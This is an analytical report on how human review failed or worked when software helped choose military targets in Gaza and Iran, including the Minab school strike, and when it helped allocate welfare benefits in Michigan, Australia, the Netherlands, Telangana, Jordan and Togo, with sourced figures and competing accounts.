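An army can't bomb buildings it believes are civilian to test its software, but it can watch them. If it watched a random sample of nominated buildings for a day before striking any, and the sample included the warehouse, the officer might see that the men with the phones were loading trucks.

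## What happened when human-approved military target lists were wrong?

People approved the targets in both the Gaza and Iran wars. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving names from a software-generated list in about 20 seconds each, an account the Israeli military disputes. In Iran, American officers approved a strike on a building that their database listed as part of a naval base, although it had been a primary school for about ten years.

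Accounts from Gaza mostly describe how officers reviewed targets in general, and outsiders can rarely connect the software to a particular bombing. In Iran, satellite images, video and missile fragments document one strike in detail, but accounts of how it was approved come mainly from unnamed officials.

### Scoring people and buildings in Gaza

Since October 2023 the Israeli military has used at least two programs to help choose targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings, and Lavender, according to officers who worked with it, scores people.

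The military wrote on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel automatically extracts current intelligence and makes recommendations to an analyst, with the goal that each recommendation completely match the analyst's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said that in the war of May 2021 the software produced 100 targets a day, and the army attacked half of them.

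Reviewers reduce errors only when they disagree with a wrong recommendation, so a complete match between their decisions and the system's recommendations is an odd aim for them, though a reasonable one for software developers. If managers treat every mismatch as a defect, analysts may learn to agree with the system.

The main account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. He interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The software had learned the traits of known members and looked for similar traits in everybody else. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise a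 person's score. Commanders set the threshold score for becoming a target and could lower it to lengthen the list. In the first weeks of the war, the list reached as many as 37,000 people.

According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and found 90% of them correct. If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake. This figure is not an estimate of mistaken killings, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and the threshold kept changing. The true error rate could also have been higher if staff checked the names against the same phone data the software used.

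The officers knew that Lavender tended to misidentify certain kinds of people, including police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The warehouse case involves this last kind of error.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and reviewed dozens a day. He mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women. This check could catch a woman the software had picked by mistake, but not a wrongly listed man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about five weeks of full-time work, compared with about six years at 20 minutes each.

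Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man entered his family's home, and the army often bombed him there. Sometimes he had left before the bomb fell, and the strike killed his family but not him. Two of the officers said that in the early weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The New York Times separately reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike.

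For the wives, children and neighbours, these limits may have mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. Even if the software had identified every militant correctly, an officer who followed the rule could have approved a strike that he expected to kill 15 civilians. He already knew the family was there, so only a stricter limit, set by senior commanders, would have protected them.

### The Israeli military's account

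The military rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and the army to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

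Some of the denial is compatible with what the officers said. An army can have a directive that requires an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on each name. But the two accounts conflict on whether software scored people, and the denial is hard to accept in full on that point. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, explained how his team had used software in 2021 to find unknown members of an armed group by their resemblance to known ones. He stressed that people made the final decisions. He was describing an earlier operation, though, and may not have meant Lavender.

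The 20-second figure and the 10% error rate still come only from the officers' accounts. No independent investigator is known to have examined the software and its logs, or compared the list with the people the strikes killed.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. After the first missile, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

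Sources disagree on the death toll. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, puts it at at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, as the Associated Press notes in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180.

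Counts of the children killed vary less. The UN mission put the number at about 120, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), and a later Bloomberg investigation found at least 123. Airwars, a research group that publishes the names and ages of the dead, lists more than 100 schoolchildren, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

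The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up and the watchtowers came down. The school later had a painted sports field, blue and pink walls and an online presence. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017.

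The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. But in March, unnamed officials said a preliminary assessment had found American forces at fault. Munitions experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to use in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs the American campaign, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

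### How a school stayed on the target list

The stages below combine physical evidence with press reports about the Pentagon's investigation.

| Stage | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By 2016 | The building became a school, separate from the base | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst recorded changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database | Press reports of investigators' findings |
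| Later reviews | Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database | Press reports of investigators' findings |
| Before the strike | Officials bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date | Three unnamed sources, through CNN |
| Preparing the target | Central Command officers used the old label without checking it against current images | Unnamed officials, through the press |
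| Approval | The target passed human review, but it is unclear whether it had a further, optional check | Press reports |
| 28 February | Missiles hit the school on a day when Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets | The strike is documented; the number comes from press reports |

The 2019 note is the clearest missed chance. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, the analyst had noticed changes at a site that the military still classified as a naval facility, but the note never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases are not connected to the authoritative one, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

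The New York Times reported that officers had used seven-year-old images of Minab. The age of the images can't fully explain the mistake, because the building was already a school when they were taken. The play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, and the analyst noticed the changes in 2019. Officers seem more likely to have trusted the label than to have studied the old picture and misread it.

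The officers may also have been warned about old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said officials ignored repeated prompts to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency". The prompts appeared in the Pentagon's software for preparing targets. If the sources are right, the officers knew some of their information was out of date, though not necessarily that this building was a school.

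Several people then had a chance to stop the strike. Under American doctrine, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share responsibility for verifying a target. But Just Security points out that a lawyer who relied on the same old classification would not have found the error. An optional check called target vetting examines whether the intelligence itself is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

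*UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters article on Ynet, reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, without verifying it sufficiently. This differs from leaving a building on a target list by neglect, but both could be true, since an old label would make a report of a commander there more believable. The mission also concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from the base next door. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

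### What is known about Maven's role

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Anthropic's Claude was embedded in it during the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says that the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

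None of this shows that Maven nominated the school. Officers might have loaded it into the system from an older list, or Maven might have raised its priority or matched it to a weapon. In March, officials said an AI error was unlikely. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. This account of Bloomberg's report comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the findings it describes.

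These statements can both be true. The false label came from a database, but officers may have trusted it more after it had passed through modern software. Just Security suggests that a tool like Maven "may have laundered" the error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence. A commander who sees a ranked target with coordinates and a suggested weapon can easily assume that a person or a system has recently looked at the building.

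According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures measure how well the software recognises objects in images, so they don't explain the reported failure at Minab, which was that nobody compared the label with a current image.

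Speed is another possible cause. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Reviewing about 1,000 targets for a single day is a heavy load. But the school had stood in the same place for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so planners could have checked the building in advance.

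### Two inquiries and a dispute over recklessness

The Pentagon gave its formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it, according to Egypt Independent. Cooper said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) could find no final accounting after more than 120 days.

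The investigation was still unpublished in late September, and there was no sign of its release by early December. On 6 December, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026) reported a lawsuit over the strike. It is unclear who filed it or in which court.

The UN mission published its report in September. It interviewed 73 witnesses and studied satellite images, video and photographs for all its work on Iran, which also covered the government's killing of protesters. It had no access to the country, and its chair told the Human Rights Council that the findings captured only part of what had happened, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). The mission probably also had little access to American targeting files, so its conclusions about what officers knew are less secure than those about what the missiles hit.

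The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence. The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. President Trump had at first blamed Iran for the strike, but said in June that nobody had attacked the school intentionally.

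Just Security had been more cautious about criminal liability in March. It considered the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to verify a target, but argued that relying on an outdated database entry falls well short of the intent required for a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It also doubted that commanders would be liable unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification.

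The warnings that CNN later described are much stronger evidence of recklessness than of intent. An officer who sees an alert that intelligence is old learns that there is a risk, but not that the building is a school. If the Pentagon's investigators published their findings, they could clarify what the alerts contained and who dismissed them.

### The case for the software

Defenders of AI targeting can fairly say of Minab that people made the final decisions and that the false label was older than the software used in the war. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners reportedly relied on an outdated map. Some targeting experts think better-connected systems would prevent such mistakes. A program could, for example, compare each proposed target with Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person to review.

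Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, blames the military's neglect of targeting skills. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He said targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. That decline began before the software arrived, so the software can't have caused it, although it could make commanders less inclined to rebuild the workforce.

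The argument is weaker for Gaza. At Minab, the software may have passed on a human mistake, but according to the Israeli officers, Lavender itself cast suspicion on tens of thousands of people whom no analyst had previously identified as militants. Faster checking does not answer the objection that the same technology created far more targets to check.

### The changes at Central Command

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts also receive more open-source information about civilian activity nearby. Central Command has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before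 it authorises a strike. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own.

Adding open-source information is probably the most useful of these changes, because it can give a reviewer independent evidence. A public map or the school's own web pages would have contradicted the label at Minab, while an automated check that used only the Pentagon's database would have confirmed it.

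But Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases. An analyst may catch a wrong label today and find it on next year's list, just as the label at Minab remained after the 2019 note. The new warnings will help only if someone acts on them. If CNN's sources are right, officials had alerts before the strike and bypassed them to save time. More warnings could also worsen approval fatigue. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that the Pentagon has cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, so fewer people can act on the warnings.

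### The six assumptions in practice

Both cases violate most of the assumptions behind human review, but they do so differently.

| Assumption | Lavender, as the officers describe it | The Minab strike |
|---|---|---|
| Errors show at review | Only if the software had picked a woman | Not in the file, but clearly in current images |
| Independent evidence | Officers did not have to look for any | It existed in public, but officers reportedly did not check it |
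| Time and authority to refuse | Authority yes, but about 20 seconds | Authority yes, time unknown |
| Affected person can notice and object | No | No |
| Mistakes return as feedback | Rarely, since the army stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants | Yes, after the deaths became world news |
| Someone has to answer | Officers, to their superiors | Officers and commanders, but the findings remain unpublished |

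The cases differ most in whether the military would find out about a mistake. The officers told +972 that, to save time, the army had stopped doing its usual assessments after strikes on junior militants. So if a strike killed a man who had bought a second-hand phone, the army could record him as a dead militant and never discover the mistake. At Minab, the mistake could not go undiscovered because so many children were killed, missile fragments survived and the press paid attention. A mistaken strike on the house next to the warehouse, with five people inside, would probably attract much less attention.

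### Which errors could a careful reviewer have stopped?

A careful reviewer could probably have prevented the Minab strike by questioning the date on the file. The fence, entrances and play area were visible from above, and the school was online, so checking would not have required an agent in the town. At 20 minutes per target, 42 people could review 1,000 targets in one eight-hour day. That is a modest demand on the US military, especially for buildings it had listed years before. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

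A reviewer would have had more trouble checking the report that a commander was at the site. Satellite images can show a playground but not who is in a building that morning, so the reviewer would have needed recent surveillance or a source in Minab. But once he knew the building was a school, he would have had to presume it was civilian and consider the children inside, whether or not the commander was there.

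Analysts could check very little in twenty seconds, and with more time they would have caught some of Lavender's errors too. An analyst who read the intelligence behind a name might have noticed that two men shared a nickname, or that the suspect worked for the civil defence. Checking again just before the strike could have shown that the man had left the house.

Errors about phones are harder to catch. One of the officers pointed out that people in a war lose their phones or give them to friends and relatives. The intelligence file might show every call from a number without showing who was using the phone. A recording of the user's voice might help, if the army had an earlier one to compare it with. Otherwise, only the user, his family and his neighbours know who he is, and they have no safe way to tell the army that it has the wrong person.

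Parents in Minab knew that the building was a school but not that it was on a target list. After the first missile hit, the principal could call the parents but could not reach the people who had fired it. Just Security says investigators must establish whether anyone assessed the first strike before the later missiles hit, or whether the military had programmed all the missiles in advance.

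## What happened when benefits and aid were allocated at a distance?

An agency can usually reverse a wrong decision about a benefit, but only after somebody discovers it. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, officials contacted the people they suspected of taking too much, who then had to defend themselves. In Jordan and the Indian state of Telangana, software assessed families mostly from records that other agencies held. In Togo, it ranked people by how they used their phones. The worst scandals happened in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, where people were closest to the system. Researchers in Togo published the most careful measurements of whom their method missed.

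### Accusations that people had to answer

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with their employers' reports and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent a questionnaire, often to the claimant's online account. Many claimants had stopped claiming long before and no longer checked their accounts. If they didn't reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

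The state later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Software alone had decided about 40,000 cases, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had some part in about 22,600 others, of which 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have reduced errors, though staff may also have handled different kinds of cases. Either way, a 44% error rate is far too high for accusations of fraud.

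Michigan stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in 2015. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that the people accused in those cases could sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2016, used even simpler software. It took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly into 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency. Suppose a woman has no work from July to December, claims benefits and correctly reports no income. From January to June she earns A$26,000 and claims no benefits. Her average for the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight that she was on benefits.

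The agency asked people to explain such differences, sometimes years later. If they did not reply or could not find their old payslips, the agency could use the average to calculate a debt. Much of the expected saving came from cutting out the officers who used to investigate these differences.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 the court approved a settlement that brought the total value of refunds, cancelled debts and compensation to about A$1.8 billion. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

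From 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring files by hand, but the system did not show them why a file had scored highly. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove they had paid their own share of the fees, could have to repay a whole year's benefit.

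In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of these parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax authority for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but compensation has been slow.

The model was only part of the problem. Human investigators had also pursued whole groups of parents because they used the same childminding agency. The ruinous repayments came from an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. If the system had explained its scores, a reviewer would have known why she was checking a file, but she could still have demanded all the money back.

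### Cancelled food cards in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana sells rice to poor families for one rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40. Families need a food security card to buy it, and those that own a car do not qualify. In 2016 the state began checking families with Samagra Vedika, software first built for the Hyderabad police that combines data from as many as 30 government databases. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person.

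Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) describes the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow who peels garlic for a living. The software matched her husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and in 2021 officials rejected the family's application to renew its card.

Officials made the final decision and were still supposed to check applicants in person. But they had to look up the software's answer first, and they had to give reasons and evidence if they departed from it, but not if they agreed. Bee said nobody visited her home. With help from a local charity, she traced the car to its real owner. Officials admitted the mistake but then refused her the card, saying her family earned too much. The Pulitzer Center's reporters found that this was also untrue.

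Between 2014 and 2019 the state cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The software cannot account for all of these decisions, since the state only introduced it in 2016. Some cancellations were probably right. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* compared recipients of a different Telangana benefit with a household survey and found that 16% of the households were ineligible.

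In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered Telangana to visit people to check all 1.9 million cards it had cancelled since 2016. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, The News Minute reports. About 492,000 families applied for a recheck. By July 2022 the state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5%.

The Pulitzer Center's article treats 7.5% as a minimum error rate, but the true rate could be lower or higher. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, which would make the figure too high. But officials who had trusted the software once may have trusted it again, as Bee's experience suggests. Nobody applied for about three-quarters of the cancelled cards, and some of those families may have moved away or never heard about the recheck.

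Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, replied that the old system of visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. Corruption is a good reason to supervise officials, but it does not explain why a family should have to disprove a match it was never told about. Ranjan also said that Samagra Vedika was transparent, and that several departments had tested it and found it highly accurate. The government has said that the software assigns a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. But the state refused to release the source code, citing the developer's rights, so outsiders could not check these claims.

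Telangana has since returned to local checks. In January 2024, weeks after a change of government, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the state was using the same software for new applications. A year later, the state drew up a list of 668,000 eligible families from a household survey and invited objections at local meetings, according to The Siasat Daily's *Telangana govt to begin ration card distribution from March 1*. The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes officials visiting homes to check for vehicles, among other things, which could have settled Bee's case in minutes.

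Telangana began handing out more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025, and by April 2026 its Civil Supplies Department (2026) counted 10.5 million cards in total. It is unclear whether the state still uses Samagra Vedika in this process.

### Jordan's ranking of poor households

Jordan launched a cash programme called Takaful in 2019 with World Bank support, and in 2022 merged it into the larger Unified Cash Transfer programme. Families have to apply, so they know the programme exists, but the National Aid Fund, which runs it, says that about 80% of the information on the form comes from a government registry. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the registry draws on 37 agencies, and the programme ranks families using 57 indicators of income and wealth.

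Janz and Nimeh (2025), in *Harnessing Administrative Data for Impact*, give the formula. Software estimates a household's income from details such as its size, housing and possessions, an approach called a proxy means test. Then:

Score = the higher of estimated and declared income / number of people in the household

A family qualifies if its score is below 119.2 dinars (about $168) per person per month, unless one of 11 automatic filters excludes it.

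Janz and Nimeh also list many of the weights behind the estimate. Models like this usually predict the logarithm of a household's spending. If this one does, owning one ten-year-old car raises the estimate by about 55%. A family that scored 100 dinars per person without the car would score 155 with it and no longer qualify. In Burbaita, a poor village in the south, a woman whose family had lost the benefit told Human Rights Watch, "The car destroyed us." People there said they needed their old cars to fetch water.

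The fund replied that about a quarter of recipient households own cars, and that only a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars automatically excludes a family. It also said households headed by women were more likely to qualify, other things being equal. But a female head slightly raises a household's estimated income in the weights Janz and Nimeh list, whether she is widowed, divorced or never married. The fund says the weights constantly change, so they may have been different when it replied.

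Applicants told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejected them if they declared more spending than income. The fund disputes this and says spending can exceed income by about 20%. Under either rule, a man who survives on loans and gifts has to understate his spending or invent some income. One man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars a month to get past the error message. The formula would use this invented figure if it was higher than the software's estimate.

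Jordan's programme also includes serious human checks, in which staff visit families in person or by video, correct the data and have the software rank the household again. The visits provide independent evidence, which the programme officer in the drought lacks. But Janz and Nimeh report that staff visit eligible households and often skip the others, at least those far from qualifying. A visit can therefore expose an applicant who claims to live in a tent but has an apartment. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman whose brother was deep in debt and had sold his car, but the car was still registered in his name. The visits are much less likely to help someone like him.

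The fund rarely departs from its formula. Janz and Nimeh found that about 2.5% of households that qualified by score did not receive the money, and 1.3% of those that did not qualify received it. These figures don't show whether the formula's ranking identifies the poorest families.

Even a perfect ranking would have left out many families, because more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places in the first half of 2022. By that October, the fund had received about 100,000 appeals, which it attributed to stricter eligibility rules.

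The World Bank told Human Rights Watch that Takaful was among Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes, and that technology was no substitute for contact between institutions and people. *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (World Bank, 2024) calls the programme a "shining example". Human Rights Watch would rather replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in a broad category, such as all children or all older people. This would remove errors about wealth, but each person would get less from the same budget, and the Bank argues that governments short of money should concentrate it on the poor.

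The available evidence doesn't show how many poor families the ranking misses. Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied for Takaful, enough to show how mistakes happen but not how often. *Does Social Protection in Jordan Ensure Coverage for Vulnerable Groups?* (Alhawarin and Selwaness, 2026) found that only 16% of the poorest tenth of Jordanian households in a 2025 survey received social assistance, but it warns that the questionnaire probably missed newer programmes such as Takaful.

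The programme does seem to help some of the families it reaches. Janz and Nimeh estimate that it made recipients more likely to have all their children in school, by 46 percentage points in one analysis and 19 in another. They found no gain in household income. The gap in home visits also makes their estimates less certain, because the data on families outside the programme is less reliable.

In 2025 the fund supported 248,912 households and surveyed 36,866 in the field, according to Zawya. Officials were revising the formula in 2024, and Janz and Nimeh recommended that they stop using the higher of the two income figures. Jordan planned a new social registry by the end of 2025, but Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports a delay to June 2026.

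### Phone records and satellite images in Togo

When the pandemic reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. It first used its emergency cash programme, Novissi, to pay informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter roll. It then wanted to extend the programme to poor people in the countryside but had money for only about 60,000 of them.

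Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government choose who would receive aid. They first used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. They then surveyed thousands of phone users and trained software to link their answers to patterns in their phone records, such as where they called and how much they used their phones at night. The software used these patterns to estimate the wealth of every subscriber. People in the 100 cantons could register by phone, and those with low enough estimates received money on their phones, with no official reviewing individual cases.

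The rural programme could afford to pay 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues tested how many of the poorest 29% this method would miss. They compared the method with others, for both the rural programme and a hypothetical national one.

| Method | Poorest people missed, rural programme | Poorest people missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
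| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers first, as in the original programme | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test from a full household survey | Not tested | 37% |

Togo provides the strongest case for choosing recipients at a distance. The phone method missed more than half of the poorest people in the rural programme, but every available alternative missed more. A reviewer who insisted on the older methods would have made the list of recipients worse.

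Its advantage was smaller in the national simulation, where paying farm workers, the poorest occupational group, did slightly better. A proxy means test did much better, but Togo didn't have the data to run one, and Aiken and colleagues think their simulation overstates its performance.

The figures for the rural programme also have limits. The researchers could not measure people's spending by phone, so they estimated poverty from survey answers about things like possessions. They also surveyed only people with phones. In an earlier national survey, 33% of rural women and 71% of rural men owned one. Aiken and colleagues found that the software did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but this comparison covered only households that appeared in the phone records.

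Registration probably excluded more poor people than the software did. By the paper's estimates, about 35 of every 100 poor voters in the eligible areas tried to register, and about 72% of people who tried succeeded, which leaves about 25 registered. The software correctly selected about 61% of poor people who registered, or about 15 of the original 100. This arithmetic is rough because the rates come from different groups, but it suggests that better publicity and help with registration could have reached more people than a better algorithm.

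When Aiken and colleagues used a model or phone records that were about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, enough to cancel most of the method's advantage over choosing people by area. New SIM cards caused a similar problem, since 27% of registrations did not match any usable phone history.

Many of the same researchers later ran a randomised trial of Novissi. Surveys showed that the payments improved recipients' food security and mental health, but phone records did not show these improvements. An agency that relied on phone data alone could therefore choose recipients reasonably well and still not know whether it had helped them.

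A 2025 study in Bangladesh by Aiken and colleagues compared three ways of finding poor households. A proxy means test was the most accurate, followed by phone data and then nominations by neighbours. Phone data was faster and cheaper than the other two. The researchers recommend phone data as a supplement for crises and places with poor records, not as a replacement for surveys or local knowledge.

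### Food rations in India and Kenya

India's national food programme covers about 800 million people, and officials are looking for recipients to remove. They cancelled 68 million ration cards between 2013 and 2025, according to a July 2026 parliamentary committee report summarised by PRS Legislative Research (2026). They have now identified another 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries, including about 22 million inactive cards, 3.4 million people recorded as dead and 560,000 recorded as over 100 years old.

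Many of these entries are probably out of date. But the committee also noted that biometric checks at ration shops often fail for old people and manual labourers, and that some shops have poor network connections. A card could therefore look inactive because the checks keep failing for its owner. Death records can also be wrong. The Reporters' Collective found that a government database in the state of Haryana had listed thousands of living people as dead, so they lost their pensions.

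The committee recommended that officials verify the suspect cases and find eligible households that the programme has missed. By law, the programme could cover another 7.9 million people. It is unclear whether software like Telangana's helped to identify the suspect cases. Checking those cases in person would help only people who already have a card, so finding missed households matters more for those who never got one.

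In August 2025, after funding cuts, the World Food Programme replaced equal rations in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp with a similar kind of sorting. It divided households into four categories by assessed need, and many in the categories it considered better off lost all their food aid. Refugees knew about the change and protested. It is unclear how much the sorting relied on software, so Kakuma is weak evidence about automated systems. But as in Jordan, better sorting could not have made up for the shortage of money.

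### Where were the human reviewers?

| Case | Human review of individual cases | What it missed or could not see |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | None in about 40,000 cases, some in about 22,600 | Whether the claimant had seen the questionnaire |
| Robodebt, Australia | Largely absent when the agency calculated debts | What the person earned each fortnight |
| Childcare benefit, Netherlands | Present, but poorly informed | Why the model had chosen the file |
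| Samagra Vedika, Telangana | Required, but often nominal | Whether a record belonged to the right person |
| Takaful and its successor, Jordan | Real for likely recipients | Errors about families far above the cut-off |
| Novissi, Togo | None | People without phones, and poor people with high scores |

Robodebt isn't evidence that human review fails, because the government had removed most of that review. Nor are the 40,000 cases that MiDAS decided without human review. If anything, both support having a person check an accusation before the state acts on it, because someone who telephoned the claimant or an employer could have caught many of the errors.

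The Dutch and Telangana cases are better evidence against relying on a reviewer's presence. Officials in both had the authority to disagree with the software, but the Dutch officials did not know why the model had flagged a file, and those in Telangana had to justify their decisions only when they overruled the software. Telangana could have reversed that burden by requiring evidence, such as findings from a visit, before an official cancelled a card.

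The Jordan case is the most similar to that of the drought-stricken family. Reviewers there gathered independent evidence and could change the result, but they mostly visited families that the formula had already favoured. Visiting those families more carefully would not help the others, but visiting a random sample of rejected applicants could.

Togo had no reviewers, but its researchers measured exclusion directly, so the government could compare the method with its alternatives. This supports testing the whole method, but it doesn't justify leaving individuals with no one to ask about their case.

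A system's purpose also affects which mistakes its managers notice. MiDAS, Robodebt and Samagra Vedika all looked for people receiving too much. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that a government has to find enough fraud to justify the cost of such a system. This encourages the government to accept more false matches, and a wrongly cancelled card can then look like a saving.

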